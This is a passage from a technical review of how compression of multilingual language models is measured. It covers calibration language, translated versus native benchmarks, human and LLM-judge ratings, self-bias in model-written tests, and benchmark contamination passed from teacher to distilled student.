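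Monaco and colleagues compared calibration in English, Spanish and Chinese, and described matching the calibration language to the test language as "neither a necessary nor sufficient condition" for preserving performance. Their compressed models did better on a Spanish version of MMLU after Chinese calibration than after Spanish, and Spanish calibration often gave the best results on Chinese tests. But they compressed the models only mildly, to 4 bits or by removing a quarter of the network. As in Chimoto's GPTQ experiments, a mixture of languages and subjects did better on average than any single source.

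The most recent study concerns mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed experts from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For each layer, they searched for the set of experts that best reproduced the full layer's output on the calibration text. They could remove about half of the experts before average scores fell below the original model's.

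Salim and colleagues tested pruned models on exam questions in seven languages. With moderate pruning, calibrating on English text worked about as well as calibrating on text in the test language. With heavier pruning, they report that performance fell faster when the calibration and test languages differed. However, the English sample was general web text and the matched samples were questions from the same exam, so the type of text changed along with the language.

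Another of their experiments suggests that the type of text can matter more. They calibrated on competition mathematics, English web text and varied text in Traditional Chinese. The mathematics text gave the best score on a mathematics test, as one might expect from a narrow sample. The Chinese text came within half a percentage point of that score and had the best average over that test and MMLU, even though both tests are in English. The three averages were within about one percentage point, so this is no reason to prefer Chinese, but calibrating in the wrong language evidently did little harm.

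### Compression strength, method and task

Compression strength explains part of the disagreement, if strength is measured by the damage done rather than by the number of bits. In Marie and Fujita's main experiments, the same 2-bit format lowered the English-to-Bengali score of Llama 3.1 8B by 29.4 COMET points, but that of Llama 3.3 70B by only 2.0. Borgersen and Goodwin used the 70B model, so even a perfect choice of calibration text could have recovered very little. Monaco's mild compression also left little to recover. But matching the calibration language to the test language does not always help when the damage is heavy, as the Swahili result under GPTQ shows.

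Sensitivity to the calibration language also depends on the compression method. Kurz's results are the best evidence because SparseGPT and Wanda removed the same share of weights from the same models. On English reading comprehension, Llama 3 8B scored between 50.0 and 71.4 with SparseGPT, depending on the calibration language, and between 58.5 and 65.0 with Wanda. GPTQ was also more sensitive than AWQ in both studies that compared them. Of these four methods, only SparseGPT and GPTQ adjust weights to cancel errors on the calibration sample, so they have more opportunity to fit its peculiarities. With a well-chosen sample they can score higher than the other methods, as SparseGPT did with English.

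Neither explanation accounts for the gap between perplexity and exam scores, because Kurz's team measured both on the same pruned models, so the task must be responsible. Perplexity directly measures how well a model predicts ordinary text in the calibration language, and Kurz's test text came from the same web collection as the calibration text. An exam answer depends more on knowledge that the model may share between languages. Translation probably falls in between. At 2 bits, Bengali calibration helped Llama translate into Bengali but apparently not from it, although single runs are weak evidence for that difference.

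Nobody has yet varied strength, method and task in one experiment. Until someone does, a company that needs a model for one language should try both matched calibration and a multilingual mixture, and choose between them based on results on its own task rather than perplexity. It should also draw more than one sample of each kind, since Marie and Fujita got such different scores from two English samples. If the model will serve several languages, at least one test language should be absent from the calibration text and not closely related to any language in it.

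## Translated benchmarks and human ratings of quantized multilingual models

Most of the evidence on calibration language comes from automatic scores, many of them on translated questions, and these scores may miss damage that people notice. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) reported that quantizing a model to 4 bits lowered its Japanese performance by 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16.0% in human ratings. The study's other results don't support translation as the explanation for this gap, even though the automatic tests relied on translated text.

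### Automatic scores and human ratings of the same 4-bit model

The team, from the AI company Cohere, quantized four of the company's models: Command R+ (103 billion parameters), Command R (35 billion) and two versions of Aya 23 (35 and 8 billion). They tried 8-bit weights, 8-bit weights and activations, and 4-bit weights. The main 4-bit versions of the Command models used GPTQ with 128 English calibration samples.

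The automatic tests covered ten languages for the Command models and up to 23 for Aya. The team translated MMLU into nine languages with Google Translate. They also used MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that people had translated from English. The other tests were FLORES-200, which tests translation into and out of English, and a test of whether the model answers in the language the user wants.

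Human raters judged only Command R+, in five languages. They saw an answer from the original model and one from a quantized version, in random order, and said which they preferred. Of the 300 prompts, 150 were difficult ones that Cohere had written in English and had people translate. The other 150 came from Dolly, a public set of English prompts. These were machine-translated into Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and people corrected only the French and Spanish translations.

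The table shows how much the 4-bit Command R+ loses relative to the original (negative values are gains). The Korean average excludes mathematics, and the English average excludes translation.

| Language | Automatic tests | Human raters, difficult prompts | Human raters, Dolly prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.3% | 16.6% | 9.4% |
| Spanish | 0.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 16.0% | −2.6% |
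| Korean | 0.6% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| English | 2.0% | 7.4% | 10.0% |

The human percentages measure how far a quantized model's win rate against the original falls below 50%, not how much accuracy it loses. Two copies of the same model should each win half of the comparisons. The 4-bit model won 42% in Japanese, a relative drop of 16%. If the original's answer were very slightly better every time, the loss on this scale would be 100%. An automatic loss of 1.7% and a human loss of 16.0% could therefore describe the same amount of damage.

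The human figures for single languages are also uncertain. With 150 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about eight points in either direction, which is 16% on the scale in the table. The 8-bit version's automatic scores were almost identical to the original's, yet human raters gave it a 12.0% gain on the Japanese Dolly prompts and a 12.0% loss on the difficult Korean ones, both within that range. Averaging the four languages other than English is more reliable. The 4-bit model won 44.8% of about 600 comparisons on the difficult prompts, which is probably a real loss, and 48.0% on the Dolly prompts, which could be chance.

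### Three differences besides the raters

In English too, which involved no translation, human ratings showed a larger loss than automatic tests. In the other languages, the prompts for human raters were also translated from English. Marchisio and colleagues describe the difficult prompts as realistic, but the study included no prompts first written in Japanese, French, Spanish or Korean. For these languages it compared one kind of translated text with another, so it cannot show how much damage a native speaker would miss with either kind.

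The tasks also differed, since an MMLU answer is a single letter, while the human raters read whole responses. Even among the automatic tests, the loss varied greatly by task. In Japanese, the 4-bit Command R+ lost 7.9% in mathematics and 2.5% on MMLU but gained 2.6% when translating from English, differences that the average of 1.7% doesn't show. The smaller Command R lost 13.1% in mathematics at 4 bits, averaged over five languages, but only 2.2% on the English originals of the same problems. The translated test showed more damage than the original here, though this may be because the model was weaker in those languages.

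The third difference is the scoring method. The team also had GPT-4 and a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, judge the same answers in the same way as the human raters. On the difficult prompts, the average loss over the four languages was 10.5% according to people, 12.1% according to GPT-4 and 7.7% according to the reward model. The automatic scores thus showed roughly as much damage as the human ratings. Much of the gap in the first table therefore seems to come from comparing exam scores with preferences between long answers, rather than from using machines instead of people.

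The automated judges agreed with people much less on individual languages. On the Japanese Dolly prompts, GPT-4's ratings showed a 15.3% loss, but people slightly preferred the 4-bit model. On the difficult Japanese prompts, human ratings showed a 16.0% loss, but the reward model's scores showed none.

A buyer relying on automatic tests could also misjudge which users quantization would hurt most. In the automatic tests that included mathematics, the 4-bit Command R+ lost an average of 1.4% in Japanese and Chinese but only 0.4% in German, Spanish and French. On the difficult prompts, human raters found nearly equal losses in Japanese and Korean (10.3%) and in French and Spanish (10.6%).

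### Translated MMLU and seven native tests

Researchers need native tests to find out whether translated ones are misleading. *Gold vs. Translation* compares versions of MMLU translated by the commercial service DeepL with tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. It covers 29 models with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters.

Translated and native tests usually rank models in the same order, but that is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because a model with 100 billion parameters will beat one with half a billion on almost any exam. For example, the Danish citizenship test ranks the models much as the Danish MMLU does (a Kendall's τ of 0.82), although about 95% of the citizenship questions depend on Danish society, history or culture, which MMLU, an American exam, hardly covers.

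The paper therefore asks whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once the general strength of the models is known. It fits the regression

$$N = a + b_1 \log(\text{size}) + b_2 B + b_3 T$$

where $N$ is a model's score on the native test, $T$ is its score on the translated MMLU, and $B$ is its score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in the same language. The researchers fitted it first without $T$ and then with it. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in native scores that the regression explains, so its increase measures what the translated test adds.

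| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Kendall's τ | $R^2$ without translated MMLU | $R^2$ with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish entrance and licensing exams) | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.984 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exams) | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.965 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.975 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.979 | Robust |
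| INCLUDE (Estonian exams) | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.877 | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.960 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.388 | None |

"Robust" means that the improvement was statistically significant, held up when the researchers resampled the models, and remained significant whichever of the 17 model families they left out. For the Danish tests, model size and reading comprehension already explained 95.1% of the variation, and the translated MMLU explained less than one percentage point more. The high rank correlation therefore came mostly from the models' general ability.

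The translated test works best as a substitute for Skolprov, which consists mainly of medicine, mathematics and physics. MMLU covers the same subjects, which differ little between countries. The translated test adds nothing reliable for SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events. SwedishFacts is also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so its format could be the reason. Local content cannot be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian quizzes have a lot of it and their result was robust. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has little local content and a weaker result, perhaps because it has only 224 questions.

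The researchers also added the English MMLU score to the regression to check whether the translated score merely reflected a model's English performance. The translated score still improved the prediction significantly for six of the seven native tests.

One weakness is that Belebele uses the same passages and questions in 122 languages, so most of its versions must be translations. If some models handle translated text especially well, their Belebele scores would already reflect part of that ability. The regression may therefore be weaker evidence about the effect of translated wording than about the overlap in content.

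Two tests can agree well across 29 models and still rank the best few differently. Skolprov and the Swedish MMLU had the same five models at the top, but only one model was in the top three of both. A company choosing among the strongest models would find the translated test useful for drawing up a shortlist, but not for making the final choice.

### Why good rankings don't settle the compression question

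*Gold vs. Translation* does not test compression. Some of its smaller models may be products of pruning or distillation, but the paper does not compare any of them with the model it was derived from. Any conclusion about compression loss drawn from the paper is an inference from results on unrelated models.

That inference is risky because a test can rank models well and still measure the difference between two similar ones badly. In an invented example, an original model scores 70 on the translated test and 60 on the native one, and its 4-bit version scores 69 and 55. Both tests place the original ahead. If the other models in the comparison score anywhere from 25 to 85, four extra points of loss in one model hardly affect the correlation. But the buyer would expect a one-point loss from the translated test, when the loss on the native test is five points.

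Translation errors alone are unlikely to produce a gap that large. The Swedish, Danish, Estonian and Lithuanian versions of MMLU come from a collection called EU20. Barth and Rehm (2025) point out in *Multilingual European Language Models* that human translators never validated it, and that a manual check of suspicious items found error rates of up to 2.3%. If the errors affected both models equally, leaving them to guess on 2.3% of the questions, a true loss of 5 points would appear as about 4.9.

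### Benchmark scores and users' votes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared benchmarks with human judgments. They reviewed 2,024 papers and found that about 61% of the benchmarks used untranslated text. In a separate experiment, they ranked 30 models for each language by benchmark score and by rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

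In Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a collection of questions from real Chinese exams, and 0.47 for a translated MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that translated benchmarks are not enough and localized ones are crucial. But the comparison uses one native test in one language and only 30 models. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.42 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.13 to 0.71 for the translated MMLU.

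Their other results suggest that the subject matters more than translation. Two translated tests tracked Chinese users' votes better than the native exam did: ARC, a set of school science questions (0.82), and MGSM (0.86). A version of MMLU with human translations reached 0.49, barely better than the machine-translated one. If unnatural wording were the main problem with MMLU, careful translation should have helped more. The American content of its questions is a more likely cause. (The translator of the first version is itself in doubt, since Wu and colleagues name Google Translate and Barth and Rehm name ChatGPT.)

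*Gold vs. Translation* criticizes this kind of comparison for not controlling for general model strength. It also looks at how different models rank, so it has the same limitation for studying compression loss.

### AI judges that prefer translated wording

Many evaluators now use a language model instead of human raters. This can bring provenance back into the scoring even when the prompts are native, because the judge may prefer translated-sounding answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. Their main test covered 30 languages, with 200 items from Belebele in each:

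1. Take a reference text and use a translation model to translate it into another language and back.
2. Keep the pair only if the two versions differ in length by no more than 5%, since judges often favor longer answers.
3. Ask the judge which version is better, then ask again with the order reversed.
4. Discard the pair if the judge changes its mind.

The bias score is the share of the remaining pairs in which the judge chose the machine-translated version:

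$$S = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge chose the machine version both times}}{\text{pairs where the judge made the same choice both times}}$$

If a judge is consistent on 160 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of them, $S$ is 0.25. The judge picks the reference in the other 120, so a positive $S$ does not mean that it picks machine translations more often than references.

GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plenty of training data and much more in languages with little, such as Amharic, Khmer and Zulu. The reference texts may be good human translations, as most of Belebele must be. The test therefore measures a preference for machine-translated wording, and it is probably weaker evidence of how a judge would treat text written directly in the language.

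Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. The judge may favor text whose internal representation resembles that of English, and it may favor text that is easy to predict from an English translation. The machine version won more often when its representation was closer to that of English, and also when it was easier to predict. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot trace the bias to particular training data.

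Their remedy is a training method that splits the judge's representation of a text into two parts. One part learns to capture the two suspected causes, and the judge bases its decision on the other. This reduced the bias score from 0.247 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.083. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because the paper's other experiments give scores of 0.031 and 0.147 for what appears to be the same complete method. On a test of how often judges pick the better answer in 23 languages, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 88.6% for a judge trained from the same model on the same data.

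Compression may make a model's output more like translated English, and a biased judge might then fail to penalize the change or even reward it. Nobody seems to have tested this. On the Japanese Dolly prompts, GPT-4 judged the 4-bit model more harshly than people did, the opposite of what such a bias would produce, but little bias would be expected in Japanese. The risk is greater in a language like Zulu, where human raters are also harder to find.

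### A test that would isolate provenance

To measure what translation does to compression loss, an experiment would have to change the provenance of the questions and nothing else. It would use one original model and one compressed version, with the same calibration text, software and settings throughout. For Swedish, it would need four versions of the test:

| | Natural wording | Translated wording |
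|---|---|---|
| Swedish content | Questions written in Swedish | The same questions, translated into English and back by two different people |
| American content | Questions that a Swedish writer composes from a list of facts | The original English questions, translated into Swedish |

Comparing the two cells in a row shows the effect of wording, because the content is the same. Comparing the cells in a column shows the effect of content, which existing studies do not separate from wording. Editors would have to check that both items in each pair have the same answer and are equally difficult.

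The scoring must also be the same in every cell. Exam questions should be scored by accuracy. Swedish speakers should rate longer answers on a fixed scale without knowing which model wrote them. They should see the natural wording of the question in both cases, so that a clumsy prompt does not affect their ratings. The same design would suit translated safety prompts.

For each row, the result is a difference in differences:

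$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ (O_i^{\text{nat}} - C_i^{\text{nat}}) - (O_i^{\text{tr}} - C_i^{\text{tr}}) \right]$$

Here $O_i$ and $C_i$ are the scores of the original and compressed models on question $i$, in its natural or translated version. If $D$ is positive, the translated wording hides some of the loss.

The experiment would need about 1,900 questions per row to distinguish a $D$ of two percentage points from zero, and four times as many for one point. This assumes that compression changes whether an answer is correct on 10% of the questions, independently in the two versions. The terms in the sum then have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the number of questions needed for two points is (1.96 × 0.45 / 0.02)². Skolprov, with 545 questions, and SwedishFacts, with 1,292, are both too small. The 4-bit Command R+ lost only one point in total on the machine-translated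 MMLU, which suggests that mild quantization would be a poor choice for the first experiment. Any effect of provenance would be easier to find in a 2-bit or heavily pruned model.

A company that only has to choose a model for Swedish users can leave out the translated prompts. It needs to measure how much quality is lost to compression on prompts that Swedish speakers wrote, with the same raters scoring the original and compressed models.

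## Test data written or already seen by the teacher model

Test writers and translators are much harder to find for a language like Bemba, spoken mainly in Zambia, than for Swedish, so some evaluators ask a large language model to write the test. If that model is also the teacher of a distilled student, the student's score may overstate its ability, because the student learned from the model that wrote the test. A student's score can also be inflated on a test written by people if the questions were in its teacher's training data.

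### Models that wrote and marked their own translation tests

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured how much a model gains from writing the test. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and translated into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish:

1. One of the models writes 200 texts in, say, Bemba. The prompt sets a topic, style and length for each text to keep them varied.
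2. All three models translate the texts into English.
3. The model that wrote the texts scores every translation from 1 to 6. For each text, the scores give a ranking in which 1 is best and ties are possible.

The self-bias of model $i$ is

$$\text{bias}_i = r_{i,i} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} r_{i,j}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test that model $j$ wrote and marked. A negative value means that the model ranks itself higher than the other two rank it. These are the averages over the four languages:

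| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model ranked first on its own test, and Claude ranked last on the other two. The formula probably exaggerates the problem because it includes no neutral ranking. Gemini's and GPT's tests each favor the model that wrote them, which lowers Claude's rank, and the formula counts this as part of Claude's bias.

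To isolate the bias from writing the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own scores with scores from MetricX, which is unrelated to any of the three models. The self-bias fell to −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT and −0.093 for Claude. They also had the models score translations of texts that people had written, and the self-bias was −0.302, −0.443 and −0.303, respectively. They conclude that the two biases compound. The combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone, but for Gemini and GPT it is smaller than the bias from scoring alone. This comparison is rough because the texts were different, but scoring seems to matter more than writing. An independent judge would remove most of Claude's advantage but only a little of GPT's.

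### Source text with and without a reference

In the main experiment, the model wrote each text together with an English reference translation. Xu and colleagues suspected that a model doing both jobs would avoid anything it couldn't translate. They therefore also asked for source texts alone and compared the MetricX error of the translations:

| Language | What the model wrote | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
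|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | Source only | 8.49 | 5.33 | 4.07 |
| Bemba | Source and reference | 2.73 | 4.76 | 3.89 |
| Aymara | Source only | 12.9 | 10.4 | 8.29 |
| Aymara | Source and reference | 7.54 | 9.60 | 8.13 |

Writing a reference as well as the source text lowered the error in all six cases, so the texts apparently became easier to translate, but it is less clear that they became easier for their author in particular. If writing both had tailored the texts to the author's strengths, dropping the reference should have reduced the self-bias for all three models. On Bemba, dropping it weakened the bias for Gemini (from −0.591 to −0.515) but strengthened it for GPT (from −0.202 to −0.253) and Claude (from −0.617 to −0.763). Asking for source text alone therefore does not remove the bias.

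Gemini's large improvement may simply be due to repetition in its output. In Bemba and Aymara, it sometimes got stuck repeating the same words, and such text is almost impossible to translate well.

### Why the advantage was greater in low-resource languages

Self-bias nearly disappeared when the models wrote the source texts in English:

| Direction | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Bemba | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
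| Bemba→English | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| English→Aymara | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Aymara→English | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |

Xu and colleagues think this is because all three models write varied English, but each reuses a small set of its own words and phrases in a language it handles poorly. A model may translate its own stock phrases more easily than a competitor does. In support, they found that vocabulary variety was about the same across the three models' English texts but differed widely across their Bemba and Aymara texts.

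They also tested the idea by selecting, from each model's 200 texts, the 50 most similar to one another and the 50 least similar. With MetricX as the judge, the more varied texts reduced the self-bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the varied texts may also have differed in length or difficulty.

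The evidence from the stuck texts is weaker. In one Aymara text, Gemini repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and its own translation reduced this to "various other activities". Xu and colleagues' percentages imply that Gemini had a small advantage, removing the repetition in 12 of its 89 stuck texts, while GPT did so in 8 and Claude in 5.

The difference between directions might also arise because neither the models nor MetricX can judge Bemba well, so random errors hide any bias in translations from English. An experiment with chatbot prompts counts against this, since the answers to Bemba prompts were presumably in Bemba too, yet the models still showed self-bias. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 with English prompts and −0.385 with Bemba ones, and Claude's went from 0.005 to −0.180. GPT's hardly changed (−0.205 and −0.218), so knowing a language well does not always prevent self-bias.

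### What a student would have to inherit

Xu and colleagues tested no distilled students, so their results do not show whether a student inherits its teacher's advantage. A student could inherit it only if the advantage comes at least partly from how the teacher translates, or from a style that the student copies and the judge scores highly, and if the student learns it from its training data. This seems most likely when the teacher wrote the source texts as well as the translations. A student that has seen only Bemba written by people has had little opportunity to learn how its teacher translates the unusual Bemba that the teacher itself writes.

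Even a real inheritance might not make compression look harmless. If the teacher gains $a_T$ points from having written the test and the student gains $a_S$, then

$$L_{\text{measured}} = L_{\text{true}} + a_T - a_S$$

Suppose a student's true loss relative to its teacher is 2 points, and the test data's origin inflates the teacher's score by 4 points and the student's by 1. The measured loss is then 5 points, which overstates the gap between student and teacher. The student also looks 1 point too good compared with a rival that learned from a different teacher. If the student inherits the teacher's full 4-point advantage, the measured loss is correct and only the comparison with rivals is wrong.

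An experiment could measure this by distilling the same small model from two teachers, A and B, and testing both students on texts by A and on texts by people:

$$I = (Q_{S_A,A} - Q_{S_B,A}) - (Q_{S_A,H} - Q_{S_B,H})$$

Here $Q_{S_A,A}$ is the score of A's student on A's texts, and $H$ stands for the human texts. A positive $I$ would mean that A's student does better on its teacher's texts than its general quality explains. The scores would have to come from people or from a metric unrelated to either teacher.

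Xu and colleagues found that their three models agreed on the order of three weaker open-weight models, and they consider model-written tests reliable when models differ greatly in quality. That helps little in evaluating compressed models, where the difference of interest is often a point or two.

### GPT-5.1 as teacher and reference at WMT26

A teacher can also write the references. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *ESTS at WMT26*, describe six entries in the model compression task, three for English to Chinese and three for English to Egyptian Arabic. They removed 63% to 80% of the parameters of gpt-oss-20b by deleting most of its experts, then retrained what remained on translations by GPT-5.1, a much stronger OpenAI model. They used 43,997 translations for Chinese and 9,999 for Arabic. The WMT (2026) rules allow such extra training data in the unconstrained track.

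For an early idea of the quality, Martin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 translate the 198 test documents and used the results as pseudo-references, machine translations that stand in for human ones. GPT-5.1 was thus both the students' teacher and the author of the references, though it was not the model that the team had compressed. The table sets the internal scores beside those that Gowda and colleagues measured officially, without any references:

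| Target language | Experts kept per layer | Internal xCOMET | Official CometKiwi | Official MetricX error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 32 (original) | 0.431 | – | – |
| Chinese | 6 | 0.413 | 72.44 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 5 | 0.409 | 71.40 | 3.45 |
| Chinese | 4 | 0.384 | 68.90 | 3.74 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 32 (original) | 0.258 | – | – |
| Egyptian Arabic | 10 | 0.271 | 62.02 | 5.84 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 8 | 0.265 | 60.81 | 6.05 |
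| Egyptian Arabic | 6 | 0.238 | 56.78 | 7.01 |

Within each language, the students ranked in the same order on all three metrics, so the pseudo-references were good enough for deciding how much to prune. But this agreement doesn't test for bias, because all the students for a language learned from the same GPT-5.1 translations. Any advantage would be about the same for each student and so wouldn't affect their ranking.

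It would not cancel out in the comparison with the original model, which had no such training, so $a_S$ may be larger than $a_T$. The internal scores would then understate the loss. In Arabic, the student with ten experts per layer outscored the original despite having lost 63% of its parameters. Retraining may have improved the model's Egyptian Arabic, or the student may only have learned to phrase things as GPT-5.1 does. Martin and colleagues warn that their scores may favor translations resembling GPT-5.1's, and point out that the retraining also prevents the comparison from isolating the effect of compression.

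The Chinese students all scored below the original, so GPT-5.1's references did not guarantee a gain. The Arabic case can't be resolved from the official results because the organizers did not run the uncompressed gpt-oss-20b. Scoring that model's translations with CometKiwi and MetricX would be an easy check, and so would testing against new pseudo-references from an unrelated model.

### Passing on test answers through medical questions

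Leaked test items in a teacher's training data (contamination) can help even a student that has never seen them. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, demonstrated this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each:

1. Train a teacher on the test questions and their answers.
2. Let the teacher score the options of other questions, from a collection of medical exams called MedMCQA.
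3. Train a fresh student to reproduce those scores.
4. Test the student on GPQA.

The student in the main experiment was a two-layer version of BERT, a 2018 language model. After ordinary training on the medical questions, it scored 25.76%, about the same as guessing. After distillation from a contaminated teacher of the same size, it scored 73.94%. OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models, had scored 77.3%.

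The student's training minimizes a mixture of two errors:

$$L_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{soft}}$$

$L_{\text{hard}}$ measures the student's mistakes against the correct medical answers, and $L_{\text{soft}}$ measures the student's distance from the teacher's scores. With $\alpha = 0$, the teacher has no influence. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the student already reached 48.5% on GPQA.

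The control here is a student trained without a teacher rather than with a clean one, so the 48-point gain includes anything that distillation itself contributes. That contribution can't be large in this case, because a clean BERT model contains almost no information about graduate-level science to pass on. The lack of a clean-teacher control matters more for the newer models in the study. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.85% after distillation from a contaminated three-billion-parameter one, but without a student of a clean Llama teacher for comparison, it is unclear how much of that score came from the leak.

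Contamination also distorts the measured loss from compression. The two-layer teacher scored 95.45%, so its student appears to have lost 21.5 points, although neither model had any real ability.

### Search models with a clean-teacher control

*Training on the Test Model* (Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney, 2024) supplied the missing control in a study of search engines. Its teacher models read a query and a document and estimate how relevant the document is. One teacher was trained on ordinary search data. The other was trained on the same data plus leaked relevance judgments from a test collection, which made up less than 0.1% of its examples. Each teacher then scored documents to train a student, and the training procedure was the same apart from the leak. Comparing the two students therefore separates the effect of the leak from the effect of distillation itself.

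The effect was largest on TREC COVID, a collection of medical queries about the pandemic. The measure below, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. The three students had different training objectives.

| Model | Clean teacher | Contaminated teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 0.590 | 0.746 | 0.156 |
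| Student (MarginMSE) | 0.610 | 0.690 | 0.080 |
| Student (KL divergence) | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.051 |
| Student (RankNet) | 0.604 | 0.718 | 0.114 |

The RankNet student gained the most, even though it learned only from the teacher's ranking of the documents, not its scores. Hiding a model's internal scores, as many commercial providers do, would therefore not stop the leak.

The leak raised every student's score but made distillation look worse, because it raised the teachers' scores more. Students of clean teachers beat their teacher by 0.014 to 0.020, while students of contaminated teachers trailed theirs by 0.028 to 0.089.

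Not all the measures improved. Mean average precision, which takes more of the ranked list into account, fell from about 0.16 to 0.09 for all three students, and Kalal and colleagues suspect overfitting. On two collections of general web queries, contamination changed the students' nDCG@10 by between −0.019 and 0.017. These changes are too small and too mixed to call inflation.

Some of the gain on TREC COVID may also be real skill, since a model can learn about medical search in general from the leaked judgments. Leaking a web collection instead raised the KL student's score on TREC COVID by only 0.006 for one collection and 0.017 for the other, compared with 0.051 for TREC COVID's own judgments. So the gain is mostly specific to TREC COVID, but only a test on new medical queries could show how much of it is real skill.

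The bi-encoder students are the most relevant to a study of compression because they use a faster design that processes queries and documents separately. Kalal and colleagues report bi-encoder results only with contaminated teachers, so the size of contamination's effect on these students remains unknown.

### Lists of numbers and a clean teacher

In both of those studies the student learned from a teacher's judgments, but the students of commercial chat models usually get only text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether contamination can pass through text unrelated to the test.

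The teacher, Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B model, was first trained on the main GPQA set, which includes the Diamond questions. It then produced either 3,000 number sequences or answers to 3,000 general questions from Dolly. The student, the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, learned from one of these outputs and took the Diamond test. In the control, the student learned from the output of a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark.

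They repeated the experiment with the science questions in ARC-Challenge, but this teacher saw only the training questions, not the test questions.

| Test | Teacher's output | Student before | With clean teacher | With benchmark-trained teacher | Difference between teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Numbers | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.80 | 1.52 |
| GPQA | Dolly answers | 26.26 | 26.26 | 31.31 | 5.05 |
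| ARC-Challenge | Numbers | 50.00 | 47.44 | 56.31 | 8.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly answers | 50.00 | 49.23 | 57.25 | 8.02 |

In the first row, the student gained 3.54 points on GPQA from lists of numbers, but more than half of that gain also appeared with the clean teacher. The remaining 1.52 points are three questions out of 198, probably from a single training run. The five points with Dolly answers are only ten questions. The other three students in the study also improved on GPQA with both kinds of text, by 2.0 to 6.6 points, which makes pure chance less likely, but they had no clean-teacher control.

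The ARC-Challenge results are much stronger, but they do not show contamination, because the teacher was trained on training questions and distillation is meant to pass on the skill it gained. The results do show that the effects of a teacher's training can reach a student through lists of numbers. This did not happen with the Gemma models, whose ARC-Challenge scores changed by less than one point. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that these models were already too good to improve much. That explanation fits the larger model, which started at 89%, better than the smaller one, which started at 78% and whose teacher scored 89%.

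Researchers do not understand well how numbers could carry such information. Training on a benchmark changes a teacher's weights, which may slightly shift all its outputs, including the numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those outputs may then change in the same direction. But earlier work on number sequences, cited by Mansurov and colleagues, found that the student had to start from the same base model as the teacher, and Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B are different models.

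### Why a search for copied questions finds nothing

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. For these students, they would be searching medical questions, ordinary search data or lists of numbers. They would find no test items there, because the items are only in the teacher's training data, which is usually secret if the teacher is a commercial model.

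Searching for similar meanings instead of identical words doesn't solve the problem. *Data Laundering* used a model that measures similarity of meaning to compare the GPQA questions with the training questions in MedMCQA and in RACE, a collection of reading comprehension exercises. It found 47 fairly similar pairs in MedMCQA but only two in RACE. The small BERT student still scored 69.16% on GPQA after learning from RACE. When the researchers replaced all the answer options in MedMCQA with identical strings of the letter "a", the student scored 50%.

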